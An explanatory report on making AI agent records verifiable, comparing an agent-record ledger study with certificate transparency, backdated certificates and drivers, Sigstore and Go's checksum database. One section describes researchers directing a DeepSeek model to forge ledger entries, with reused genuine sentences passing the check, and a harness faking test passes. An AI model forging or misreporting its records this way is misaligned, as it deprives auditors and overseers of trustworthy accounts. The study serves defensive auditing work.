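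The checking program looks only for exact matches. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for splitting the file into messages, plus a short list of exemptions for text that the harness itself legitimately writes. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call.

Each row's hash in the ledger covers the row's content and position but not its time, so an operator who owns the database could change a row's date without breaking the chain. The outside timestamp still shows when the newest row existed. According to Dai and colleagues, adding the time to the hash would take only a tiny change.

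### How well the comparison worked

The most convincing test fixed all its rules before any of the records were made. It used 84 clean records from three harnesses running GPT-5.5, and 66 altered copies. The two comparisons together found 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 additions, 16 of 17 changes and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for invented or changed messages raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those records, correctly, because SWE-agent had lost tool calls.

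When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger of a different run, the check flagged every one, so the rules were not simply too lenient to raise an alarm. An earlier test had found 109 of 115 alterations, but it is weaker evidence because the check also flagged 37 of 115 clean records until the researchers added unplanned exemptions.

They also gave a DeepSeek model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add a false message that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the check tested only whether the sentence was in the ledger. For example, a forger could copy a true mid-run report that the tests passed and place it at the end of the run, after a later change had broken them. A stricter rule that limits such reuse caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records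 from one harness.

A harness can also put a false result in both the model's input and the record. In 11 runs, the researchers' modified harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model received it, so the proxy copied the false result too. The process on the agent's machine had logged that the test program ended with an error, which revealed the false result in all 11 runs. This check raised no alarm in 14 runs without falsified results.

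### What the second recorder can miss

The proxy never receives a run's final tool output if the harness doesn't send it back to the model. One of the two missed alterations was a final test result that the researchers had changed from "FAILED" to "PASSED". The program's error code can reveal such a change, but it can't show what the rest of the output contained. The bank has the same problem if a run ends with the database's confirmation, and would need the database's log to check that confirmation.

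The 14 tasks were also limited to coding, and each run lasted at most seven minutes. An agent that works for weeks, hands tasks to other agents or uses services on many machines can act in more places, and the bank would need a recorder at each of them.

The largest assumption is that the operator is honest. The researchers gave the harness no network connection except through the proxy and no permission to write the other recorder's rows. A dishonest operator can remove both restrictions, or build a false ledger during the run and have it timestamped immediately. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator therefore needs a copy of the records that somebody else holds.

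### The model provider's copy

The company that supplies the model receives every request and generates every reply, so it may have such a copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs within 24 hours. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and both checks gave the same results with either version. In later runs with two other harnesses, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, and those copies also matched.

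These copies don't last long. OpenAI stores replies from its Responses API for at least 30 days by default and keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, with some exceptions. Customers with "zero data retention" have no stored replies to retrieve. Anthropic does not keep API conversations by default, but it requires 30 days' retention for certain models (*API and data retention*). Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, and gives detecting misuse as the main purpose of the retention. The bank should not assume it could retrieve these copies for an audit.

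If a customer complains in January about a change made on 10 March, the provider will have deleted its 30-day copy about nine months earlier. The auditor, not the bank, therefore has to fetch the provider's copies within the 30 days and keep them, or at least their hashes.

For customers whose sessions its Compliance API covers, Anthropic stores transcripts of local sessions in apps such as Claude Code for six years by default. An auditor can use them as a copy outside the bank's control. But they come from the user's machine, so they may repeat whatever the app recorded there. They are also much weaker evidence in a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the app and stores the transcripts.

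New privacy options may leave auditors without an outside copy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI is testing a system that can leave customers' data on infrastructure they control. Anthropic plans a similar option. Such options protect the bank's customers but again leave the bank with the only full copy. A provider could perhaps avoid this conflict between privacy and auditing by keeping only a hash of each call and its nonce.

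### Counterparties and gateways

A counterparty is anyone the agent deals with in the course of its work. Many of them keep records for their own reasons:

| Agent's action | Who else may have a record | What that record may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Pays a supplier | The supplier's bank | Whether anyone approved the payment |
| Uploads code | The code host | What the agent tried before the upload |
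| Emails a customer | The customer's mail provider | Whether the agent or a person used the account |

The counterparty's date is often more reliable. For example, a code change usually has a date from the uploader's computer, which can be false, but the host can record when the upload arrived. However, counterparties delete records on their own schedules and may refuse to release them without a legal order, so the bank should agree with them on access and retention before the agent starts work. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely comparing its record with the agent's. The comparison is easier if both records contain the same reference number for each action.

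A gateway between the harness and the model provider can be another source. Many agents already use one, often called a router, to reach several providers through a single service. But *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that an ordinary router can read everything that passes through it and rewrite a tool call before the agent receives it. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) cites a survey of 428 routers, which found cases of malicious code inserted into tool calls. To the harness, a false call from a router would look like one the model had written, and a recorder on the bank's side of the router would copy it unchanged.

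Both papers propose running the gateway in trusted hardware. The design in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* also returns a signed record that ties the request's execution to the complete response. If only the harness receives this record, the harness can still discard it. The gateway could make the omission detectable by numbering its records and sending their hashes to the auditor.

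The auditor also has to read the gateway's code, because trusted hardware runs whatever code it is given, as *AI Identity* notes. If the gateway hides messages from the company that hosts it, as the design in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* does, the host has no readable copy to keep, so someone other than the bank must store the messages or their hashes from the start.

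## Backdated web certificates and signed drivers

Both web certificates and Windows drivers have documented cases of backdating. For each, a rule became stricter on a set date but exempted older items, and signers could make a new item look old by choosing an earlier date.

### The end of SHA-1 certificates

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a website. A certificate authority (CA) checks that the applicant controls the site and signs a hash of the certificate. Browsers accept the certificate if they trust that CA. For years, many CAs used the hash function SHA-1. As attacks on SHA-1 improved, it became more likely that a forger could create two certificates with the same hash, have a CA sign the harmless one, and copy the signature to the other.

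CAs and browser makers had therefore agreed to ban new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Older ones stayed valid, so browsers needed a way to tell old from new. According to Mozilla's 2016 investigation, *WoSign and StartCom*, Firefox and Chrome rejected any SHA-1 certificate whose "notBefore" date, the start of its validity, was 1 January 2016 or later. But the CA chooses this date, and no cryptographic check ties it to the day of signing. If a CA signed a certificate in June 2016 and gave it a notBefore date in December 2015, browsers would accept it.

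Some companies had good reason to want a new SHA-1 certificate, because their older equipment could not handle the replacement, SHA-256. In February 2016 the payment processor Worldpay asked for an exception to get eight SHA-1 certificates for its payment terminals. The browser makers reluctantly agreed after a public discussion, which a company with a backdated certificate could avoid.

### Sixty-two certificates from one Sunday

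Mozilla found 62 SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, a Chinese CA, that were all dated Sunday, 20 December 2015, China time. WoSign's staff apparently issued certificates of this type by hand, since the start times normally fell within office hours on working days, with a gap for lunch. The start times on these 62 certificates were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it highly unlikely that the staff had worked a 24-hour shift that Sunday and approved an unprecedented number of requests.

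Six of the 62 also contained a signed timestamp from a public Certificate Transparency log that WoSign did not run. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* sets the two dates side by side (times in GMT):

| Website | Start date chosen by WoSign | Timestamp from the log | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| modai.cc | 20 Dec 2015, 12:02 | 31 Dec 2015, 10:20 | 10 days 22 hours |
| puxbao.com | 20 Dec 2015, 07:49 | 31 Dec 2015, 10:30 | 11 days 3 hours |
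| passport.huayingjuhe.com | 20 Dec 2015, 03:40 | 31 Dec 2015, 10:24 | 11 days 7 hours |
| yffsc.com | 19 Dec 2015, 20:37 | 4 Jan 2016, 10:11 | 15 days 14 hours |
| congfubao.com | 20 Dec 2015, 08:29 | 5 Jan 2016, 05:52 | 15 days 21 hours |
| my.xbniao.com | 20 Dec 2015, 07:48 | 18 Jan 2016, 05:33 | 28 days 22 hours |

The log's timestamp is inside the certificate, so WoSign must have signed the certificate after the log issued the timestamp. The certificate for my.xbniao.com therefore cannot be older than 18 January. This no-earlier-than bound proves the backdating because the certificate's own date is earlier. A timestamp token kept beside the certificate would have been weaker evidence, because a genuine December certificate could also have received one in January.

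WoSign blamed a delay between application and issuance, combined with a software bug. But of the 898 certificates it had issued with log timestamps, all but these six had gaps of 51 hours or less, and most gaps were under three hours. Three of the six timestamps are from 31 December, when SHA-1 was still allowed, so backdating those certificates gained nothing.

These six had log timestamps only because they were a premium type of certificate, which Chrome displayed differently when it came with log timestamps. The evidence against the other 56 is circumstantial. Many had a matching SHA-256 certificate for the same site, dated 2016. For congfubao.com, the log stamped the two matching certificates 17 seconds apart, which suggests that WoSign made them together. Mozilla said only that this was possible for the pairs without a log timestamp.

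A researcher found better evidence in July 2016 while testing an automatic service run by StartCom, another CA. He changed one value in his request and received two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015 and both among the 62. Apparently somebody had built that date into WoSign's software.

### StartCom and the browsers' response

WoSign bought StartCom, an Israeli company, in November 2015 without disclosing the purchase to Mozilla. On 8 June 2016 a StartCom certificate for the Australian payment processor Tyro appeared in a public log. It used SHA-1 and was dated 20 December 2015. Tyro's previous SHA-1 certificate, from a different CA, had expired the day before.

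If the date was right, Tyro had switched to an unfamiliar CA six months early, just before Christmas and while StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade, and had then left the certificate unused until the last moment. Mozilla found it more plausible that Tyro had run out of time in May 2016 and that StartCom had backdated the certificate. The certificate also combined StartCom's new style of serial number with an older signing certificate. Mozilla knew of only one other StartCom certificate with this combination, and it was also for Tyro.

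WoSign at first defended most of the certificates as normal orders. In October it admitted to backdating 64, according to Markham's (2016) summary for Mozilla, *WoSign*. That total matches Mozilla's 62 plus the two for Tyro. Some were backdated intentionally, and bugs had triggered the same mechanism for others. WoSign's chief executive had approved the Tyro certificates himself, and the company announced that he would lose his post.

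Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* calls the backdating the most serious of WoSign's many failures. Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had "knowingly and intentionally misissued certificates", and Google and Apple took steps similar to Mozilla's.

Mozilla blocked only new certificates from both CAs, because removing trust completely would have stopped all their existing certificates from working. Its code checked whether a certificate's notBefore date was earlier than 21 October 2016. The new rule therefore relied on the same date field that WoSign had just falsified. Mozilla had acknowledged this weakness in its proposal. It counted on public scrutiny and threatened to remove both CAs permanently if anyone discovered more backdating.

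### How Certificate Transparency dates a certificate

Certificate Transparency gives browsers a date that the CA does not choose. It works like this:

1. The CA sends several logs a preliminary version of the certificate, which contains the site's name, its key and the CA's chosen dates.
2. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This contains the time on the log's own clock and amounts to a promise to add the certificate to the public list.
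3. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the SCTs and rejects the certificate if it has too few.
5. Site owners and researchers read the logs and look for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The deadline for keeping this promise is the maximum merge delay, conventionally 24 hours. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains that the delay let logs reply to the CA immediately and add the certificate later.

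Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs embedded signed certificate timestamps (SCTs) from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. The logs must have at least two different operators, and at least one log must still be in good standing when Chrome checks the certificate, so a CA that runs its own log can't meet the policy without another operator's log.

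Chrome can also use the logs' dates to reject new certificates from a CA it no longer trusts, which removes the weakness in Mozilla's 2016 rule. Ayer (2026) says in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that Chrome uses the date of the earliest SCT. Suppose Chrome stops trusting a CA's new certificates on 1 June, and on 10 June the CA issues one dated 20 May. Honestly run logs give it SCTs dated 10 June, so Chrome rejects it.

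This moves the trust from the CA to the logs. Because Chrome uses the earliest timestamp, one dishonest log could get the late certificate accepted by stamping it 20 May. If Chrome used the second-earliest timestamp instead, this would take two dishonest logs.

The merge delay limits how far a log can lie about a certificate that it does add. Let c be the time when the log really receives the certificate, d the time it writes in the SCT, and D the maximum merge delay. The log can't add the certificate before c, and it has promised to add it by d + D. It can keep the promise only if

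c − d ≤ D.

With a 24-hour delay, the log can backdate by at most a day without breaking its own rule. WoSign's gaps of 10 to 28 days would have far exceeded that limit.

Someone still has to compare the dates, which Ayer does by reading log entries in order. In May 2026 he reported that an entry in a new log was timestamped earlier than the entry before it by more than the merge delay. The log's operator replied that it had broken no promise because it had never sent out SCTs for those entries. Ayer argued that the log's signature on its whole list was enough proof, because if auditors also needed the SCT, a log could avoid detection by giving a backdated one only to the CA it was helping. He considered this violation too short to justify rejecting the log, and nothing in the discussion suggests fraud.

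### What the logs cannot prevent

A log can issue an SCT and never add the certificate. Hardenize points out that a CA colluding with two log operators could produce a certificate that browsers accept and no monitor sees. If the CA ran one of the logs, it would need the help of only one other operator. Browsers can help expose this by checking whether the certificates they receive are in the logs. Google receives reports from such checks, although the known cases it has complained about were caused by overloaded logs.

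The logs also record false certificates the same way as true ones. In 2015 a WoSign customer who controlled only his own pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, obtained a certificate for github.com by adding that name to his request after WoSign had finished checking it. A log would have listed this certificate with the right date, and a reader could have recognized it as false only by knowing that GitHub never asked for it. The same customer had earlier got a certificate for a university's main website by mistake, and WoSign still had not revoked it almost a year later.

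A CA that expects to lose its trust could log certificates early and hand them out after the cut-off. But the logged version fixes the site's name and key, so the CA has to know its future customers when it logs the certificates. This leaves less room for fraud than the stamped openings of Sahir's sessions.

Some browsers don't check SCTs. Chrome does, but it stops requiring them once its list of approved logs is 70 days old, so that an outdated copy doesn't reject certificates from newer logs.

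### Broken logs

Logs have failed several times without any sign of dishonesty. On 30 June 2021, Google's monitoring found a fault in Yeti 2022, a log run by the CA DigiCert. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, traced it to one flipped bit in the hash of a single entry. Nobody could repair the log, because they would have had to find data that matched the altered hash.

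agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) blames a hardware error or a cosmic ray and reports that the failure had no effect on web users or site operators. Certificates already contained SCTs from other logs. A bank that lodged its agent's chain heads in only one log would have no such reserve.

In March 2025 several DigiCert logs fell behind. Blevins (2025) announced the backlog in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, and two days later Chrome's team asked for two of the logs to stop accepting certificates until DigiCert had fixed them. Refusing a submission inconveniences the CA, which has to use another log, but accepting it and then missing the deadline breaks a signed promise. An overloaded anchoring service for agent records faces the same choice, and it should probably refuse too, so that the operator knows at once to try another service.

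Another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, had irreparable errors, and Chrome retired it in July 2025. Ibarra Lopez (2025) explained in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that the log's SCTs dated before 24 July still count, but only if the certificate also has an SCT from a log that Chrome has not retired. This is an exception for old items, like the one for SHA-1. Someone who stole the retired log's key could backdate an SCT, but they would still need one from a working log, and an honest log would make the certificate public.

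### Static logs

The older logs follow RFC 6962, the 2013 standard, and answer each request from a database. This was expensive for Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA. Aas reports that its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year in cloud services and that each log took up 7 to 10 terabytes for six months of certificates. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed worldwide in 2013. Readers who tried to download everything often overloaded the logs, and limiting their download speed made it harder to spot bad certificates quickly.

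In 2023 Valsorda proposed logs made of static files, called tiles, each with 256 certificates or hashes. The Merkle tree is unchanged, but a log can serve the files from cheap storage without computing a separate answer for every reader. Most of the advantages are lower costs, but the main change for dates is that a static log adds a certificate before returning the SCT. The CA waits slightly longer, and the SCT it gets also includes the certificate's position in the log.

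Under Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Chrome has accepted applications from static logs since 1 April 2025, and their maximum merge delay is one minute. By the inequality above, such a log can backdate an entry by at most one minute without contradicting its own list. This is a reason for a service that handles agent records to store a chain head before confirming it, as static logs do with entries, because the operator then receives proof that the head was stored rather than a promise to store it.

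*Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reported that Let's Encrypt's year-long trial of the design was ending successfully. Let's Encrypt then planned to stop adding certificates to its old logs on 30 November 2025 and to shut them down on 28 February 2026. Its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* page now lists only static logs, of which two, Sycamore and Willow, are in full service.

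Chrome has also tightened its requirements for CAs. A CA could previously issue a certificate without logging it, although the certificate would not work in Chrome. DigiCert announced that from 1 June 2026 it would log every public web certificate, including test certificates, because of Chrome's rules for the CAs it trusts.

### Drivers with forged signing dates

A driver is a program that lets Windows work with a device such as a printer or a graphics card. Many drivers run in the kernel, the core of the system, where a malicious one can take over the computer and hide from security software. For a long time, Windows accepted kernel drivers that publishers had signed themselves, with certificates from outside CAs. Waxman (2026) writes in *Advancing Windows driver security* that these CAs vetted publishers with varying care and that the programme gave no assurance that the code was safe.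 Publishers had to protect their signing keys themselves, and thieves stole some.

In 2016, starting with Windows 10 version 1607, Microsoft required new kernel drivers to carry its own signature. It made exceptions because many people still depended on older drivers. Microsoft (2016) listed one for drivers signed with a certificate that a recognised CA had issued before 29 July 2015. Computers upgraded from an earlier version of Windows were also exempt, as were those with Secure Boot, a start-up protection, switched off.

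The first exception was meant to exempt old drivers, but it depended on the age of the certificate. Someone who held the key to an old certificate could write a new driver, sign it and backdate the signature. Windows then treated the driver as an old one, because it did not require reliable outside evidence of when the driver was signed.

In July 2023 Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported that attackers had used this weakness to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. The keys to more than a dozen suitable certificates were circulating online, including some from a 2015 leak. Other people used the same method to run pirated software. Cisco Talos noted that investigators can sometimes expose a forged signing date by comparing it with the date the driver was compiled, but a forger can change that date too. WoSign's log timestamps were much better evidence because WoSign could not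 edit them.

Microsoft blocked all the certificates that Cisco Talos had identified. This stopped the known abuse but left the exception in place for any other old certificate whose key had leaked or might leak later. The advisory that followed, Microsoft (2023), mostly covers a different abuse, in which attackers used several developer accounts to get Microsoft's own signature on malicious drivers. Microsoft suspended the accounts. The malicious drivers needed no false date, so stricter date checks would not have stopped them.

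Microsoft closed most of the gap in April 2026, nearly ten years after it began enforcing the rule. Current versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server 2025 no longer trust drivers from the old programme by default. Instead of the date, Microsoft now relies on a list of reputable older drivers and publishers, compiled from two years of data on the drivers that computers load. Backdating a driver's signature does not help a forger if the list does not cover the driver.

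The change is deliberately slow. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, a computer starts in a trial mode, which blocks nothing and lasts for at least 100 hours of use and three restarts (two on servers). If the computer loads an old driver that is not on the list, the count starts again. A computer that regularly uses such a driver may therefore never start blocking and so remain open to the old attack.

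### Exceptions for old agent records

An exception for old items gives people a reason to backdate new ones, unless someone other than the person who benefits can prove how old the items are. Rules for AI agents will need such exceptions too, because operators can't go back and add outside timestamps to last year's records.

Suppose the bank decides that an auditor will reject any approval dated 1 June or later that lacks an outside timestamp, but will still accept older approvals without one. If a supervisor forgot to approve a credit limit, the bank's staff can write an approval in July and date it 20 May so that it needs no timestamp.

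The bank can prevent this with little work before the rule begins. On 31 May it hashes all its existing approvals, combines the hashes in one Merkle tree, and has an outside authority timestamp the root. The auditor then accepts an approval as old only if the bank can prove it is in the tree. This resembles Microsoft's list of older drivers, but the bank doesn't have to publish the approvals or judge which are reputable. The timestamp proves only that an approval existed by 31 May, so one dated 10 March could still have been written in April.

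The AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market is of this kind, since it usually lasts until their design changes significantly. A vendor that redesigns a loan-scoring agent in January 2028 could gain by dating the redesign to November 2027. A regulator could ask for a hash of the exempt version with an outside timestamp from before 2 December 2027. That would prove the design existed before that date, but the regulator would still need sales contracts or customers' records to show that it was on the market.

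Honest companies will sometimes miss the deadline for proving an item's age, and a strict rule would then reject genuine records. Mozilla faced a similar problem with WoSign's existing customers and chose to keep relying on a date it knew the CA could forge. For agent records, a verifier can instead treat an unstamped old approval as unproven and look for other evidence, such as the supervisor's email or the database's own log.

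## Timestamps and logs for software packages

Windows accepted backdated drivers because it had no reliable evidence of when they were signed. Sigstore, an open-source service for signing software packages, needs that evidence for every signature because its certificates expire after ten minutes. Several public code registries now use Sigstore. Its *Cosign v3 is now available* lists Homebrew (May 2024), Python's PyPI (November 2024) and Java's Maven Central (January 2025), as well as NVIDIA's NGC, which began signing AI models in July 2025.

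### Ten minutes to sign

A publisher with a long-lived signing key has to guard it for years. Sigstore instead creates a new key for each signing. Suppose Ana, an invented developer, releases version 2.4 of her package at 10:00 on 3 March. As Sigstore describes the process, it would go like this:

1. Ana logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which gives her signing program a token that confirms who she is.
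2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. It sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that ties the key to Ana's email address from 10:00 to 10:10.
4. The program signs the package with the private key.
5. It sends the package's hash, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.

When someone downloads version 2.4 in June, the certificate will have been expired for three months. The verifying program therefore checks whether the signature already existed during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid, which requires a time from someone other than Ana. A passing check shows that whoever signed had logged in as Ana at about that time. Sigstore's *Threat Model* notes that it doesn't show whether a thief was using her account or whether the package is safe.

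A wrong time would make the expired certificate usable again. Suppose Ana secretly modified her program to save the temporary key, and the project closed her account in May. In June she signs a malicious version 2.5 with the saved key, which still matches the March certificate. The verifying program rejects the package if the recorded signing time is correct, but accepts it if that time is 10:05 on 3 March. A thief who copied the key could do the same, although this is difficult because Sigstore's programs normally keep the private key only in memory.

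### Rekor's own clock

When Rekor v1 adds an entry, it reads the time from its own clock and signs a statement containing it. Ana can't alter this statement without Rekor's key.

Rekor does not include an entry's timestamp in its Merkle tree. Its operator, or an intruder with its key, can sign a second statement that gives the same entry a different time. The entry's hash stays the same, so every inclusion and consistency proof still passes. Sigstore's documentation describes the timestamp as "mutable in Rekor without detection". Its *Threat Model* describes how an intruder on the Rekor server could make signatures from outside the certificate's ten-minute lifetime look valid.

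An outsider could still detect a large change to a timestamp from the entry's position in the log. Suppose Ana's June signature is entry 9,000,000 but has a March date. A monitor that saved a checkpoint on 1 April, when the log held 7,000,000 entries, can show that Rekor added the signature after that day. Sigstore's 2022 *Security model* page says that forging times is hard in the long term but much easier over short periods. However, the standard check only compares the stated time with the certificate, so a user's program would accept the forged date even if a monitor had evidence against it.

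### A separate timestamp authority

Rekor v2, released in October 2025, no longer supplies a time. The signing program instead gets an RFC 3161 token from a timestamp authority, and the verifying program checks that the token's time falls within the signing certificate's ten-minute validity period.

Sigstore recommends timestamping the signature, not the package. If Ana had timestamped only the hash of a package on 3 March, the token would prove that the package existed that day, but she could still have signed it in June. A token issued for the signature on 3 March would prove that she had signed the package by then. The bank likewise needs to timestamp the signatures on its approvals, because a timestamp on only the text "limit 20,000" doesn't show when the supervisor signed it.

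Splitting the work between two services also makes an attack harder. Someone who breaks into Rekor v2 can't choose a signature's date, while someone who steals the timestamp authority's key can, but still has to put the signature in the public log, where others may notice it.

Sigstore's default settings list "sigstore.dev" as the operator of both the timestamp authority and the public Rekor log. Separating the two services therefore helps if an intruder takes over one of them, but much less if somebody controls the whole organisation. Users can choose an authority run by GitHub, DigiCert or FreeTSA, or run their own. Using another authority makes backdating harder only if the verifying program requires that authority's token. If the program accepts a token from the default authority instead, a forger can use whichever authority is easier to compromise.

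A signing program can also require a reliable time. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that the company's AICR software will not use Rekor v2 without a timestamp authority. It adds that if the program's saved list of services is out of date, the program may fall back to Rekor v1 and record only a warning. The date then comes from the log's own clock again.

Sigstore has announced that its public service will keep Rekor v1, rather than the new design, Rekor v2, as the default "for the foreseeable future". Earlier in 2026, OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 Sigstore*, a report to the foundation that hosts the project, still described the switch as expected "in the coming months". The project may prefer to disrupt its users only once, because Rekor v2 requires changes to signing and verifying programs, and the coming move to signatures that resist quantum computers will require more. Anyone can already choose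 v2, which is in full service. Users who stay with v1 can also add an authority's token, and Cosign, Sigstore's main signing tool, does so by default "when appropriate".

### PyPI's attestations

PyPI accepts attestations, signed statements that link a package file to its publisher. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI's official publishing workflow creates them by default for projects that use its Trusted Publishing system, so most of those projects needed no changes.

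The attestation format in the Python Packaging User Guide's *Index hosted attestations* was designed around Rekor v1, and every log entry has a field for the time from the log's clock. Rekor v2 doesn't provide that time, so the developer jku (2025) proposed a new field for RFC 3161 tokens. A reviewer agreed that this called for a new version number, because it changes what verifying programs have to check. The published format still has only version 1, although it lets signers add other sources of time, including RFC 3161 tokens and Roughtime. The change is presumably less urgent now that Sigstore has decided to keep Rekor v1 as the default.

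The format also lets the verifier choose whether to check the log entries. A verifier that checks them must confirm that each entry's time falls within the certificate's validity period. If it skips them, it has no outside evidence of when the publisher signed. Because the certificates expire within minutes, it would then have to reject nearly every package or accept expired certificates without knowing when they were used. If it accepted expired certificates, Ana's June signature would pass without anyone having to falsify a time.

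### Four libraries that missed a wrong time

Comparing a signing time with a certificate's dates sounds simple, but libraries in four programming languages have got this kind of check wrong.

According to Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48816*, the JavaScript library read the time from Rekor's entry even when the package came with only an inclusion proof and not the log's signed statement of the time. The proof was genuine but didn't cover the time, so whoever supplied the package's signature file could enter any date. The developers fixed this in version 3.1.1. A verifier of agent records could make the same mistake by accepting a date that comes with a valid proof without checking that the proof covers the date.

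NVD's *CVE-2026-48791 Detail* reports that the Java library lost its check altogether in version 2.0.0. Someone who had stolen a temporary key could then reuse it with an old certificate. Sigstore has a shared set of tests for such libraries, but the test for this check was faulty. Version 2.1.0 restored the check.

OSV's *GHSA-hhfg-fwrw-87w7* (2024) reports that the Python library did not sufficiently check log times. OSV's *CVE-2026-54787* (2026) describes a related flaw in the Go library, which did not compare the signing time with the expiry date of certain long-lived keys, so somebody with an expired key could still sign. Neither advisory reports that anyone used these flaws to backdate a package.

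### The Go checksum database

The Go programming language has a log that works without dates. Cox and Valsorda (2019), in *Proposal*, wanted to make sure that everyone who downloads a given version of a module, as Go calls its packages, gets the same code. Not even the module's author should be able to change a version after its release. When a developer adds a module, the go command (Go's standard tool) works as follows:

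1. It asks the database for the hash of that module and version.
2. If the database has no record of the version, it fetches the code and adds one.
3. The database returns the record, its number in the log and a signed checkpoint.
4. The go command checks that the record is in the log and that the log is consistent with the last checkpoint it saved.
5. It compares the hash with the code it downloaded, and stops if they differ.

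The record contains hashes, and the checkpoint contains the log's size and root hash, but neither contains a time. The database therefore establishes the content of each version and the order in which it added them, but it can't by itself show that a security fix came out before an attack. This order can also differ from the order of release, because the database may add a version only when somebody first requests it.

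When a checkpoint has no date, an outside party, such as the auditing service Source Spotter, can record when it received the checkpoint. Its *Checksum Database Auditor* showed a checkpoint for 50,138,204 records that it had received at 07:53:50 UTC on 15 February 2026, so all of those records existed by then.

Source Spotter's main purpose is to detect cheating in the database. agwa.name has run it since 2020 and does not work for Google, which runs the database. Source Spotter looks for inconsistent checkpoints and for two hashes under the same module and version. In February 2026, its page listed no cases of either. Developers can also upload the checkpoint their own go command saved and find out whether it is consistent with the others.

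Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations certify each version, with a majority deciding. They rejected this because it would be more expensive and because an attacker who secretly took over a majority could still go undetected. With one public log, an attacker has to show a false record to everybody or keep showing the victim a separate version of the log. The go command stores its last checkpoint, so it would detect the mismatch if the victim connected to the real log again even once.

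Go's database also makes it harder to single out a victim by serving the log in fixed blocks of hashes. A request for a complete block doesn't reveal the size of the log the developer last saw. If developers had to request a proof for that exact size, an attacker could give the victim only even sizes and everyone else odd ones, and then recognise the victim by the next request.

### Dates in Git and in build records

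Many Go modules come from Git, the program that most software projects use to store their code and its history. Git records each change as a commit, with one date for when somebody wrote the change and another for when somebody committed it. By default, both dates come from the developer's computer, but the developer can set either to any value.

Each commit's hash covers its dates and the hash of the commit before it, so a Git history is a hash chain. As with the bank's chain, the developer can rebuild the whole history with false dates and sign it again.

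Commit dates can end up in Go's checksum database, which is a permanent log. When a developer uses a Go module at a commit that has no version number, Go generates a version name that includes the commit's date and time, such as v0.0.0-20260310140547, followed by part of the commit's hash. The database then records that name. The log proves that the name hasn't changed since it was added, but it doesn't verify the time in it, 14:05:47, which the committer supplied.

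Build records usually have more reliable dates because someone other than the developer writes them. SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines provenance as a signed statement of how a package was built. It can include the build's start and finish times, which the build service fills in. If GitHub builds Ana's package, she can't easily change those times. But a company that builds packages on its own servers controls the dates, just as the bank controls the dates in its agent's record.

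deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* also lists the date of the entry in Rekor among the contents of a SLSA attestation. That date must come from outside the signed statement, because Rekor receives the statement only after the build service has signed it. A verifier should keep the two apart. The build service vouches for the build times, while the log or a timestamp authority vouches for when the signed statement existed.

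### The systems compared

| System | Who writes the entry | Whose clock | Is logging mandatory? | Who monitors | What the verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | The logs, after a certificate authority submits a certificate | The logs' | Yes, in Chrome | Site owners, researchers and browser makers | Certificates with too few log timestamps |
| Sigstore with Rekor v1 | The log, at the signer's request | The log's, unless the signer adds a token | Normally, but PyPI's format makes the check optional | Signers and volunteers | Signatures dated outside the certificate's ten minutes |
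| Sigstore with Rekor v2 | The log, at the signer's request | A timestamp authority's | Normally | Signers and volunteers | Signatures with no token, or with one from outside the ten minutes |
| Go checksum database | Google's server, when somebody first requests a version | None | Yes, by default, for public modules | Source Spotter and module authors | Code with a different hash, or an inconsistent log |
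| Git history | The committer | The committer's | No | Anyone with a copy | Broken hash links, but not false dates |
| SLSA provenance | The build service | The build service's | Depends on the registry | Maintainers and users | The wrong file, source or builder, if the user has set such rules |
| Typical agent record | The harness | The operator's or vendor's | No | Usually nobody | Broken hash links, if there is a chain |

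### Public packages and private records

Thousands of people may download the same version of a package, and they should all get the same hash. Their programs compare hashes automatically, so an attacker who changes the package for everyone is likely to be caught quickly, even if nobody reads the log. By contrast, the record of the bank's session with customer 4471 may go unread unless he complains, and nobody outside the bank has a copy to compare it with.

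Go's private modules show how much this depends on publicity, because they don't go into the log. A company must list them in its settings so that the go command doesn't look them up, since even a module's name could reveal a secret project. Cox and Valsorda accepted this because they assumed developers already trust the servers that hold their own company's code, but a customer or regulator can't assume the bank is trustworthy.

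Sigstore's public log would also reveal too much about the bank. Each entry includes the signer's certificate, which can contain an email address. If the supervisor signed her approvals this way, anyone could count them and see when she worked. The bank could run a private copy of Sigstore, but it would then control the certificate authority, the log and perhaps the timestamps.

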